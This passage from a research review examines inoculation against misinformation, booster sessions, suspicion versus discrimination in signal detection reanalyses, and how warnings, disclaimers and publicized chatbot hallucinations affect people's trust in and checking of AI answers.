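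| Second video | Gain in memory | Gain in motivation | Resistance after 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | – | – | 0.23 |
| Warning only | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Original repeated | 0.33* | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Explanation only | 0.27* | 0.12 | 0.44* |

*For memory and motivation, an asterisk marks a statistically significant gain. For resistance, it marks the one group whose effect exceeded the original 0.30, though all four effects were significant.

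The explanation worked best by a wide margin, which supports the memory account. The other results fit that account less well. Repeating the original video improved memory slightly more than the explanation did, yet resistance was about the same as after a single video. The warning improved neither memory nor motivation, but it worked as well as the repetition. Some of these differences could be chance, but memory test scores evidently don't capture everything that made the explanation effective.

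The experiment also provides little evidence on whether motivation matters, since the warning didn't motivate anyone. John Banas, who co-wrote the 2010 meta-analysis, reviewed the paper and doubted that this booster could have worked. In his comments, published in the *Peer Review File*, he argued that threat gives people a reason to think, but they also need something to think about. That fits Compton and van der Linden's point that more threat doesn't always bring more resistance.

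### How much the boosters added

The boosters for the text and the game had weaker results. Some readers of the climate text read it again after about 8 days. At 29 days, the effect size was 0.48 for them and 0.28 for people who had read it once. Both groups differed significantly from the control group but not from each other. The boosted group had also read the text more recently, about three weeks before the test instead of four, so the shorter delay may explain a small part of its apparent advantage.

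In the game experiment, some players completed a new five-minute chapter in which they reviewed three techniques of their choice. They remembered the original game better than people who had played only once, but neither group showed significant resistance after 29 days.

In both experiments, a booster clearly improved memory without clearly improving resistance. A second dose probably helps, but the only one that clearly beat a single dose was a video that explained the lesson again. This conclusion is narrower than the researchers' claim that boosters consistently helped to restore the effects. Better memory may be necessary for lasting resistance but not enough to produce much of it.

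One of the other reviewers objected to calling any of this "long-term," since no one would use that term for a vaccine shown to work for 30 days. Maertens and colleagues replied that memory researchers use it for anything longer than a few seconds. They also predicted that people who received more than five boosters would stay protected for many months. This is still a guess because no one in their experiments received more than one, although the results from players who took regular tests for three months offer some support.

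### Four weeks of help from a chatbot

Repeated lessons don't always build a skill, even when each one works at the time. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people in the United States and Britain through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

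With the chatbot, people's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. But when they judged new items alone right after the conversations, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from mistaking fake items for real ones.

The decline in accuracy was not significant at the start of each session, before people had talked to the chatbot. Accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower by the end of the study, but with so few judgments per person, the true change could have been anything from a small gain to a loss of about 15 points. Rani and colleagues suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot within a session, or got tired, and then partly recovered before the next one. The study had no comparison group doing the same task without AI, so fatigue or boredom could explain some of the result. The safer conclusion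 is that three sessions of explanations about why particular items were real or fake did not make people better at judging new ones.

Participants seldom had to find the evidence themselves, although the method otherwise seemed suited to teaching people to spot fakes. They saw real examples, committed themselves to an answer, and learned why it was right or wrong. One participant said of the checking that the chatbot "did this for me, so I was fairly passive." Conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions were associated with better detection of fakes afterward, though not during the conversation. The researchers examined many such correlations, so this one may be due to chance, but it matches the evidence that people retain what they have practiced.

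The participants also had good reason to rely on the chatbot. It was a nearly ideal advisor because the researchers had removed the items it got wrong before the study. The study therefore can't show how people respond to a chatbot's own failures. It does suggest that asking one chatbot to check claims, including those made by another, may solve the immediate problem without making the user any better at noticing the next one.

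### From prebunking to chatbot failures

None of these experiments used an AI failure as the inoculation, so any application to chatbots is an inference. Someone who reads about a chatbot inventing court cases is exposed to the failure once and isn't tested on it. The closest laboratory match is the group that watched a video and then did nothing with it. Two days later, that group did no better than people who had never seen the video.

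The climate text is a more hopeful comparison. A news story about an AI failure is also specific, and it may be far more memorable. Many readers could probably still recall a month later that a chatbot had made up court cases. But the climate message prepared people for exactly the petition used in the experiment, while a chatbot's next error will seldom match the one in the story.

What readers do in the first few days may matter more than how shocking the story was. Suppose two accountants read the same article about invented citations. One then looks up the tax rulings mentioned in a chatbot answer from that morning. The other is more alarmed but checks nothing. If the results on immediate tests still hold weeks later, the first accountant should by then be the more careful of the two. An employer could get a similar benefit by giving staff a short exercise in checking their own chatbot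 answers after a publicized failure.

The comparison fails over longer periods, though. The regular tests that preserved resistance for three months always contained fake headlines, so people kept seeing what they had learned to resist. Someone who regularly checks a good chatbot also practices the method, but mostly on correct answers, which make people less careful. A training program could avoid this by planting errors, as the Berlin experiments did, but in ordinary use errors won't appear at regular intervals.

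New incidents might help keep users careful by acting as boosters. Publicized failures keep happening, and each one could remind people of the last. Whether it does probably depends on the coverage. A report that explains how a chatbot invented a source, and how someone could have caught it, resembles the video that explained the lesson again. A report that AI has embarrassed another company is closer to the video with the emotional music, which added almost nothing.

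The incidents would also have to resemble each other. A story about a chatbot insulting a customer is unlikely to remind anyone to look up a citation. And because the 2025 experiments gave at most one booster, they can't rule out the third view's prediction that people react less to each new failure. After many such stories, readers may have learned the lesson well or stopped reading them. Boosters would have the best chance of working on lawyers, because they keep hearing about the same error and already know how to check for it.

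## How far the lesson generalizes

Someone who catches a chatbot inventing a court case has learned about one error. They may then check the same chatbot's answers about medicine or tax, as lasting caution requires. They may also doubt other companies' chatbots, which makes sense only if those chatbots share the fault. A clear drawback is that they may start rejecting correct answers along with wrong ones.

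Experiments with planted errors suggest that distrust generalizes more readily than skill at catching errors. In the betting game of Dhuliawala and colleagues, more than half of the distrust caused by errors in one subject carried over to another. In the Berlin simulation, students who had learned to catch missed alarms were hardly better than others at catching wrong diagnoses. Inoculation researchers have tested how both distrust and skill generalize in many more people.

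### Protection on untreated topics

Researchers call it cross-protection when a message about one topic makes people more resistant on another. In one experiment with 120 young adults, a message meant to protect their attitudes against pressure to have unprotected sex also protected their attitudes toward binge drinking. The two sets of attitudes were already correlated, at about 0.5, so the protection only had to extend to a related topic.

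*Examining the “Blanket of Protection” Conferred by Inoculation* (2016) describes a similar test with 118 participants. Some read an inoculation message about one topic, and then all 118 faced attacks on three related topics that the message hadn't covered. The inoculated group changed their minds less than the control group on two of the three. They also argued back more against those attacks, which seems to explain most of the protection.

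If the protection comes from arguing back, a chatbot failure probably protects people less. A student whose friend praises binge drinking can argue from what they already believe, but a user who reads an invented dosage usually doesn't know enough to dispute it. Cross-protection should therefore be strongest in subjects that users know well, where they already notice most errors.

### Teaching a technique

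Inoculation against a manipulation technique is supposed to generalize more widely than a rebuttal of one claim. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested this with five videos of about 90 seconds, each on a different technique. In five studies with 5,416 Americans, participants watched one of the videos or a neutral one, then rated ten social media posts. On average, half of the posts used the technique. The table gives effect sizes for how much better the inoculated group distinguished manipulative posts from neutral ones.

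| Technique | Recognizing the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Deciding what to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

*Not statistically significant.

The posts were new to the participants, so the lesson carried over to unfamiliar examples. But a person can recognize that a sentence is emotional and still believe it, and the lesson affected participants' trust in the posts at most about half as much as it affected their ability to recognize techniques.

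Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers received a multiple-choice question asking which technique a headline used. Similar users who had not seen the advertisement received the same questions. Across 22,632 answers, the viewers did better by an effect size of 0.09, or at most about 4.5 percentage points. This was just below 0.10, which the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The gain from one short advertisement is still notable, since about 967,000 people watched one.

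Neither the laboratory studies nor the YouTube test compared teaching a technique with refuting a single claim. The main reason to think that teaching techniques generalizes better is therefore the reasonable assumption that techniques recur more often than individual claims do. The test questions also covered only the technique each video had taught, so the results can't show whether people became better at spotting anything else.

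Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, did look for that wider effect, using surveys built into the *Bad News* game. In one survey, 1,216 players rated the reliability of real examples of misinformation, nearly all of which used the six techniques that the game teaches. Their ratings fell after the game, with an effect size of 0.37. In the other survey, 968 players rated false headlines that did not rely on those techniques, and the effect size was only 0.10. Two groups saw these headlines in different orders, and the drop appeared in only one of them.

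At face value, about a quarter of the effect spread to untrained material. The comparison is rough because the surveys used different headlines and questions, and neither had a control group. The result still matters for chatbots, because an invented fact in a well-written answer is more like an untrained headline than like a post full of emotional language.

Most of these tests also included a question that told people what to look for. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, point out that people who recognize a technique when asked about it may not notice it on their own. As their title indicates, the training had limited effect in a feed. Noticing errors is harder for chatbot users, who are usually trying to finish a task and aren't asked whether the answer contains an error.

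### Skill or suspicion

People may rate false posts lower because they have become better at telling false posts from true ones (sensitivity) or because they have become more inclined to judge any post false (response bias). Signal detection theory provides a way to measure the two separately.

Suppose that every headline seems true to a reader to some degree. True headlines seem truer on average, but some false headlines seem truer than some true ones. The reader accepts every headline that seems truer than some cutoff, and the position of that cutoff is the response bias. The reader's sensitivity, also called discrimination and written d′, is the distance between the averages for true and false headlines, measured in standard deviations. The table shows what happens when a reader with a d′ of 1 becomes either more suspicious or more skilled.

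| Reader | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted |
|---|---|---|
| At the start: d′ of 1, cutoff halfway between the averages | 69% | 31% |
| More suspicious: same d′, cutoff half a standard deviation higher | 50% | 16% |
| More skilled: d′ of 1.5, cutoff halfway between the averages | 77% | 23% |

Most news is true, as are most chatbot answers. If 90 of 100 headlines are true, the suspicious reader judges about 53 correctly, compared with 69 at the start and 77 for the skilled reader. In a study that measured only responses to false headlines, suspicion would look better than skill, because the suspicious reader accepts the fewest of them.

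Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) set off the dispute over inoculation games with their reanalysis, *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. Where the true and false items were comparable, they found that the games made players more suspicious but no better at telling true news from fake.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, report a signal detection analysis of the survey of 1,216 players. Discrimination improved by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the shift toward answering "false" was 0.37. The apparent gain in skill from the game was almost entirely an increase in suspicion in that survey.

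The reanalysis also casts doubt on the experiment in which regular tests preserved the game's effect for three months. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that players were still more suspicious after 13 weeks but had never become better at telling true headlines from false ones. However, each test contained 18 false headlines and only three true ones, so a modest improvement would have been hard to detect.

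The inoculation researchers replied with a meta-analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which found that inoculation made people better at telling true items from false ones without making them more suspicious. Stafford finds this fairly persuasive but notes that all the data came from the research group's own studies. If those studies shared a flaw, such as false items that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more of them would not remove it.

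A second meta-analysis reached the opposite conclusion. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combines individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy training made people more likely to judge information false, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for accuracy made them better at this without making them more suspicious. Feedback had no significant effect on either discrimination or suspicion. Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment couldn't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback, but if the findings on news headlines carry over, payment may have had the larger effect.

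The results depend heavily on which headlines researchers choose. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* explains that a game could appear to improve judgment just by making players more suspicious, if the false items seemed believable at first and the true ones did not. Players who lowered every rating would then switch many false items from "true" to "false" while changing few of their verdicts on the true ones.

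Even the order of the headlines can matter. A study of 1,002 Indian adults found an unusually large improvement in discrimination, 0.45. But everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and switched the two sets for about half of them. Neither discrimination nor suspicion changed significantly. Their sample was large enough to detect an effect of about 0.3, so they may have missed a smaller one.

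Their summary of other experiments includes one with 2,558 people that offers a little hope that skill can be taught. Players who did feedback exercises as well as the game improved slightly at discrimination, by 0.06, while those who only played did not. Suspicion also rose less with the exercises (0.16) than without them (0.35).

The dispute over games and videos remains unresolved. Even the favorable evidence comes mostly from posts that show signs of manipulation. Hallucinations often lack those signs, so chatbot users will probably find it easier to become suspicious than to get better at spotting false answers.

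### Doubting what is true

A publicized AI failure is more like a news report about misinformation than like a training game. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested such reports in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong realistic social media posts that contained a fact-check, tips for spotting misinformation, or news coverage of misinformation, depending on the group. Participants then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

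In the United States and Poland, most of the posts reduced belief in true claims as well as false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant. The researchers had written alternative versions meant to avoid this side effect, including news coverage that put the scale of the problem in context. In almost all comparisons, these worked no differently from the usual versions.

People doubted a few claims just after reading posts about misinformation, but at least in the United States, all the effects had disappeared a week later. Most of the posts also had no effect on people's trust in institutions such as the media.

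In *Echoes of Doubt* (2025), Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues ran a similar test with information about AI. In November 2023 they divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One watched a two-minute video that showed how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin being convicted of war crimes. Another watched a video about using the same tools to make a poem and picture of a car made of potatoes. The third watched nothing. Everyone then saw eight news headlines with images, four real and four AI-generated, and judged whether each event had really happened.

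The disinformation video raised the odds that people would judge an item fake by 16%, or roughly four percentage points, whether the item was real or fake. People in every group were barely better than chance at telling real items from fake ones, with an average d′ of 0.15, and neither video improved this. Most people who had watched the disinformation video said it scared them and that they did not know "what to believe anymore."

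The evidence for increased suspicion is weaker than the title suggests. The 16% figure comes from an analysis that treated each person's eight answers as independent, which can make a result look more certain than it is. When the researchers calculated a response bias for each person, the three groups did not differ significantly. The art group also fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, so the experiment can't show whether the warning raised suspicion or whether learning what AI can do was enough.

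The video gave people a reason to doubt but, as is often the case with news reports, no advice on how to spot a fake. People who said they were unfamiliar with generative AI had 33% higher odds of calling an item fake, whichever group they were in. That difference is larger than the one the video made, although people who are unfamiliar with AI probably differ from others in many ways.

These participants were judging news, not answers from a chatbot. The experiment shows that a message about AI may affect people's trust in what they read, including things AI didn't produce. Similarly, someone who hears that chatbots invent court cases could begin to doubt a lawyer's real citation.

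### From one AI to another

In 2023 the marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung published 13 experiments, with 3,724 participants, on AI failures in government. Participants learned that an algorithm or a person had made a mistake, for example in allocating benefits, and then judged how another algorithm or person would perform. An algorithm's mistake lowered expectations of another algorithm more than a person's mistake lowered expectations of another person.

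The researchers call this algorithmic transference. They attribute it to a belief that AI systems are much alike, while people differ. A general dislike of algorithms does not explain the results as well.

It is often a mistake to assume that AI systems in government are alike, since two agencies' algorithms may have nothing in common but the name. The assumption is more reasonable for chatbots, because companies train their language models by similar methods on much of the same text, and all of these models can hallucinate. A user who catches one chatbot inventing a source therefore has good reason to check sources from the others, but no reason to distrust a navigation app.

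Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis found in 2024 that moral judgments can spread too. In their first experiment, with 720 people, an assistant that was either a chatbot or a human behaved immorally. Participants thought worse of that assistant and of all assistants of its kind, and the spread was about as large for humans as for chatbots. In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and was described only as an AI or a human. The bad opinion still spread to other AIs, but no longer to other humans. Participants apparently saw the named human as an individual but still saw the named AI as representative of AIs in general.

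These findings support the hopeful view in one respect, since a scandal at one company could make users of a rival's chatbot more careful. But both sets of experiments measured opinions and expectations about other systems, and people often keep using systems they distrust. Harmful behavior by an assistant may also provoke a stronger reaction than a factual error.

Caution that spreads to other companies' systems can also do harm, because it extends the hot stove effect to them. Someone who gave up on one weak chatbot may never try a better one.

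### Knowing where a system fails

A user who has seen an AI fail once has to guess what else it will get wrong. In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied how people make such guesses. They showed participants a question that a language model had answered correctly or incorrectly, then asked whether the model would get a different question right. They collected about 19,000 judgments across 79 tasks.

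People's guesses followed patterns consistent enough for the researchers to predict, but the patterns often didn't fit the models. We expect a person who can solve a hard physics problem to manage simple arithmetic because those abilities go together in people, but they may not in a model. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their successes misled people about what else they could do. The models in that study, such as GPT-4, are now badly out of date. Newer ones fail much less often, which also gives users fewer clues to where the remaining errors are.

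Participants also changed their expectations more after a wrong answer than after a right one, so a visible failure should affect expectations about other tasks more than a single success does. But users see far more successes, and those affect expectations about other tasks too. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a system that can attempt almost anything may create an "illusion of universal competence" that hides its weaknesses in particular fields.

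Descriptions of where a system fails could replace some of this guesswork. Blanchard and colleagues' review draws its evidence for them from experiments that Ángel Alexander Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong published in 2023. The 225 participants worked with an AI to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some received descriptions of how well the AI did on particular kinds of cases. The descriptions helped people catch the AI's errors and rely on it more where it was accurate.

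Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 10. A user who knows only that chatbots make mistakes might check 10 at random and find one error on average. A user who knows that this chatbot is weakest when it cites sources can check those answers instead. If 15 answers cite sources and 7 of those are wrong, checking 10 of the 15 will find between four and five errors on average.

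In those experiments, researchers who had studied the AI's behavior gave participants the descriptions. A chatbot user who has caught a single error can't produce a comparable description. Companies could publish such descriptions, but they would have to revise them with each new version, and an outdated one could lead users to check the wrong answers.

It is also unclear whether people are more careful in subjects where they expect errors. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared how closely users examined answers in different subjects. They do cite an experiment on source-focused inoculation, which means explaining to people in advance why AI is unreliable. The message made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims.

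On this evidence, distrust spreads more easily than skill at spotting errors, mainly because it requires less knowledge. A user can doubt the next answer knowing only that it came from an AI, but finding the error in it requires some knowledge of the subject or of where that system goes wrong. The results from Canada and the United States suggest that the distrust that spreads is often weak or brief, so one scandal is unlikely to make people reject AI altogether. How people sum up the scandal may affect whether they get better at catching errors. Users who conclude that "chatbots invent sources" know which answers to check, whereas "chatbots make mistakes" applies equally to every answer.

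## Whether lower trust changes what people do

Distrust protects people only if it changes what they accept, check or reject. Researchers have tested how much it helps by lowering people's trust in AI and then showing them something false.

### A warning about AI in general

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, did this in two experiments with a total of 1,223 American adults. For the first, they had ChatGPT write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. They chose this topic because most people have heard of it but know little about it and have no firm view. A control group read about the retirement of a fictional radio host.

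Before the article, some participants read a 174-word passage warning that AI systems can repeat biases in the human writing they learn from, and that they sometimes produce falsehoods because they can't distinguish accurate information from inaccurate. This was a source-focused inoculation, so it did not mention economics. Other participants saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after the article, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Everyone then did a one-minute word puzzle and rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and eight about trusting AI-generated content.

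The passage lowered trust in AI, but the article persuaded people who had read the passage about as much as people who hadn't. The disclaimer had no significant effect on trust or persuasion. The article was also about as persuasive when it named ChatGPT as the author as when it carried a human byline.

The second experiment used a new article with seven misleading arguments, some of them backed by invented experts and statistics. One cited a fictional professor's finding that tax incentives for technology startups raised innovation and patent filings by 30%. The inoculation passage was longer this time, at 301 words, and warned that AI tools can make up this kind of evidence. Another group read a 77-word debunking after the article. It said that a fact-check had found some of the arguments misleading, and it listed criticisms of the theory. A third group read both the inoculation passage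 and the debunking.

The table shows effect sizes for people who read the article under ChatGPT's name. The third column compares their trust in AI with that of people who received no treatment. The last column compares their views on trickle-down economics with those of the control group, so 0 would mean the article had no influence. The effect sizes are calculated from the test results that Spearing and colleagues report, assuming groups of equal size.

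| Experiment | Treatment | Drop in trust in AI | Remaining influence of the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | – | 0.64 |
| 1 | Disclaimer | Not significant | 0.58 |
| 1 | Inoculation | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 2 | None | – | 0.85 |
| 2 | Inoculation | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 | Debunking | Not significant | 0.48 |
| 2 | Both | 0.72 | 0.20 (not significant) |

In the second experiment, debunking significantly reduced the article's influence (effect size 0.36), while inoculation's smaller reduction (0.25) was not significant. Only the combination left no significant difference between readers and the control group. Spearing and colleagues conclude that the combination eliminated the article's influence, although as much as a quarter of it may have remained.

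The results also don't show that inoculation was useless. Its effect did not differ significantly from that of debunking, and with about 100 people per group, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.25. The combined treatment reduced the article's influence by about 0.65, close to the sum of the two separate reductions, as expected if each helped on its own. But in the first experiment, inoculation reduced the article's influence by only 0.07. Explaining AI's faults in advance probably helps a little, but less than the drop in trust would suggest.

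Spearing and colleagues think that the inoculated readers doubted AI but didn't know enough economics to find the flaws in its arguments. A reader who distrusts ChatGPT still can't tell whether a professor found that 30% increase. The debunking supplied some of the missing knowledge. If this explanation is right, warnings about a source should help most when readers know a moderate amount about the subject, because people who know nothing about it can't find the error and experts would reject it without a warning.

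Another possible reason is overconfidence. People tend to believe they would notice misinformation, so they may have thought the passage was meant for others.

The debunking told people that the AI-written article they had just read was misleading, so it was itself a report of a visible failure. On its own, it did not significantly lower their trust in AI, but it did lower trust further among people who had first read why AI makes such errors. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. It suggests that people who already know AI tends to fail in a particular way are more likely to blame AI in general when it does, while others may conclude only that one article was bad.

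### Taking part instead of reading

Participants given the inoculation passage only read it, but *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* describes an experiment that added an educational activity for some participants. The 400 participants read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-generated one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before reading the misleading article, some received an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, either alone or with the activity.

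Both versions lowered trust in AI and reduced the article's influence on what people believed about sunscreen. The version with the activity had larger effects, but neither removed the influence completely. Reading alone helped somewhat, which supports the view that the passages in the economics experiments had a small effect that was hard to detect.

People in the activity group also received the explanation, so they spent more time on the lesson, which may account for some of their advantage. Still, the result fits the evidence that people retain a lesson better when they have to apply it. Spearing and colleagues suggest going further by letting people experience AI mistakes directly as part of an inoculation. They knew of no study that had tried active inoculation against AI-generated misinformation, and completing an educational activity is quite different from catching a chatbot's error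 in one's own work.

### A warning before a diagnosis

Warnings had more effect in a task where people could see the evidence themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to act as doctors and detect a fictional disease. Each tissue sample contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which color was more common. Participants practiced until they could diagnose the samples reliably.

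Participants then classified 60 samples while an AI recommended an answer for each. The AI was right about 50 of them. The 10 it got wrong all had a 60–40 split between the colors, and it always chose the minority color. Finally, the researchers switched the AI off and had participants classify 25 more samples to see whether they had picked up its mistake.

In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no figure. The second and third experiments, with 198 and 243 adults recruited online, used a general warning that diagnostic AI systems are not infallible and may be biased. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but got no help from the AI.

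The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Information about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
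| 3 | General warning, no AI help | 4% | 6% |

People who had been alerted to the AI's errors made fewer errors themselves in every experiment, but not all the differences were significant. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure, but only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase, and it never differed significantly from the "80% correct" group. This evidence only weakly supports Vicente and Matute's advice that companies state how often an AI is wrong instead of how often it is right.

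The general one-sentence warning clearly helped in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while the AI was on. Warned participants followed the AI's wrong answers on 32% of the samples where it erred, whereas people working without the AI got only 4% of those samples wrong.

After the AI was turned off, people who had received no warning or figure kept making the AI's mistake fairly often. Those who had read the warning or the 20% figure made fewer such errors in all three experiments, by 12, 14 and 9 percentage points. The first and third differences were not significant on their own, but a real benefit is likely because all three were in the same direction. These results cover only the first few minutes without the AI, since the online experiments took about 14 minutes in total.

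The warning seems to have worked without making people trust AI much less. At the end of the third experiment, participants who had used the AI with a warning rated their trust in healthcare AI at an average of 6.24 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.31 among those who had used it without one. Later behavior still changed somewhat, whereas in the economics experiments behavior hardly changed even though trust fell.

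People's estimates of the AI's accuracy predicted their behavior no better. In the first experiment, the group given no figure estimated that 22% of the recommendations were wrong, the closest of the three groups to the true rate of 17%, yet it copied the most errors. The "80% correct" group estimated a higher error rate than the "20% wrong" group (35% against 27%) but tended to copy the AI more.

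In all three experiments, people who trusted healthcare AI more also copied more of its errors, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.42. Trust therefore accounted for roughly 12–18% of the variation in how many errors people copied. The researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported more trust because they had followed the AI and never noticed its errors.

### Why warnings helped in one task and hardly in the other

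The most likely reason is that people could see the AI's errors in one task but not in the other. A warned participant looking at tissue cells could catch an error by looking again, because the evidence for the right answer was on the screen. Someone reading about trickle-down economics couldn't tell that a statistic was invented just by rereading it.

Another result from the diagnosis task supports this. After the AI was turned off, five of the samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. In the second experiment, people who had no warning classified these samples in line with the AI's bias 66% of the time, compared with 59% for people who were warned. The difference was not statistically significant. The warning helped more when a second look could settle the question.

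Whether people are looking for errors may matter too. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed people genuine content and content with minor or major hallucinations. A warning made them better at detecting the hallucinations without significantly reducing their belief in the genuine content. But these participants had to rate how truthful the content was, so they were already thinking about errors. Spearing and colleagues had told their participants only that the study was about how people process information on economic affairs. Most chatbot users are similarly not prompted to look for errors.

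A warning about a particular tool might also work better than one about AI in general. The "20% wrong" message described the system that participants were about to use, while the economics passages covered AI tools of every kind. With a stated error rate, unlike a vague caution, people also know how many errors to expect. Someone who knows that 20% of the recommendations are wrong but has found no errors in the first 30 has reason to suspect that they missed some.

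However, the diagnosis experiments don't show that giving a specific figure made the difference. With the AI on, the figure of 20% in the first experiment reduced errors by 16 percentage points compared with no figure. The general warning reduced them by 13 points in the second experiment but only 3 in the third, although its wording was the same. The comparison is also rough because the first experiment used students and the others used adults recruited online. A proper test would give both messages to similar people in the same task.

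Repetition may explain more, because the AI in the diagnosis task made the same mistake ten times, giving people many chances to discover that the warning was true. In the second experiment, 93% of those who had read the warning said they noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who hadn't. A warning may mainly help people recognize the first error, after which they know what to watch for. Chatbot errors are rarer and more varied, so noticing one is less help in spotting the next. Ordinary chatbot use is closer to the economics article than to the tissue samples in this respect, and also in how hard the errors are to see.

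### Disclaimers and better cues

The weak results for ChatGPT's disclaimer match the wider pattern that Blanchard and colleagues found. General warnings had the least effect, while descriptions of where a system fails looked more promising. One of the trials behind their conclusion, reported in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), used the same disclaimer. The researchers gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After choosing a diagnosis, the students read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half of the students also saw the disclaimer, prominently displayed.

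Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the disclaimer and 15.3% without it. This is weaker evidence against disclaimers than the paper's title suggests, because the students rarely followed ChatGPT. They gave its advice about half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to lower it further. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out that the disclaimer halved or doubled the odds of a change.

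The cases were deliberately ambiguous, with signs of both diagnoses, so following ChatGPT wasn't clearly a mistake. The trial can show whether a disclaimer makes students less willing to take advice, but not whether it helps them reject bad advice. The disclaimer may have had a different benefit, which was to prompt students to explain why they disagreed with ChatGPT. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who had seen the disclaimer gave an explanation, compared with 51% of the others, though the difference narrowly missed significance.

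Disclaimers did better in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), in which Bo, Wan and Anderson tested three ways to reduce overreliance on a language model's advice. One was a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, another highlighted words where the model's output was uncertain, and the third removed the direct answer so users had to work it out from the advice. The 400 participants answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, or estimated quantities from images.

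On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer was the best of the three interventions at improving appropriate reliance, and it took people no significant extra time. The other two made people accept fewer wrong answers but did not improve appropriate reliance. Blanchard and colleagues interpret the same experiment's results less favorably, stressing that the interventions generally failed to help people tell good advice from bad. Even so, a disclaimer that people see while weighing an answer may work better than one shown after they have read a whole article, as it was in the economics experiment.

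Participants' confidence also generally rose more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to rely on the model. People who have just made this mistake may therefore feel especially sure, and be less likely to check if they later have doubts.

People who doubt an AI's answer don't always check it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which 77 people used a language model to answer quiz questions, summarize articles and plan trips, while the researchers planted plausible false information in its answers. The people who relied most on the model often copied whole paragraphs, and they accepted some of the false information despite hesitating over it.

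Blanchard and colleagues think making answers easier to check is more promising. In one large experiment they review, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources make an answer quicker to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to check.

More thorough training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician, a publication for doctors, describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, whose suggestions were error-free for one group and contained deliberate, clinically significant errors for the other. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted it, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on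 diagnostic reasoning. All of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

### Who checks and what they gain

If lower trust helps in ordinary use, it should be because people check more. *The Decision to Verify* reports an experiment that recorded checking instead of asking people about it. The 199 participants answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant species after Brazil. A chatbot answered each one, getting three right and three wrong. Participants could also search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

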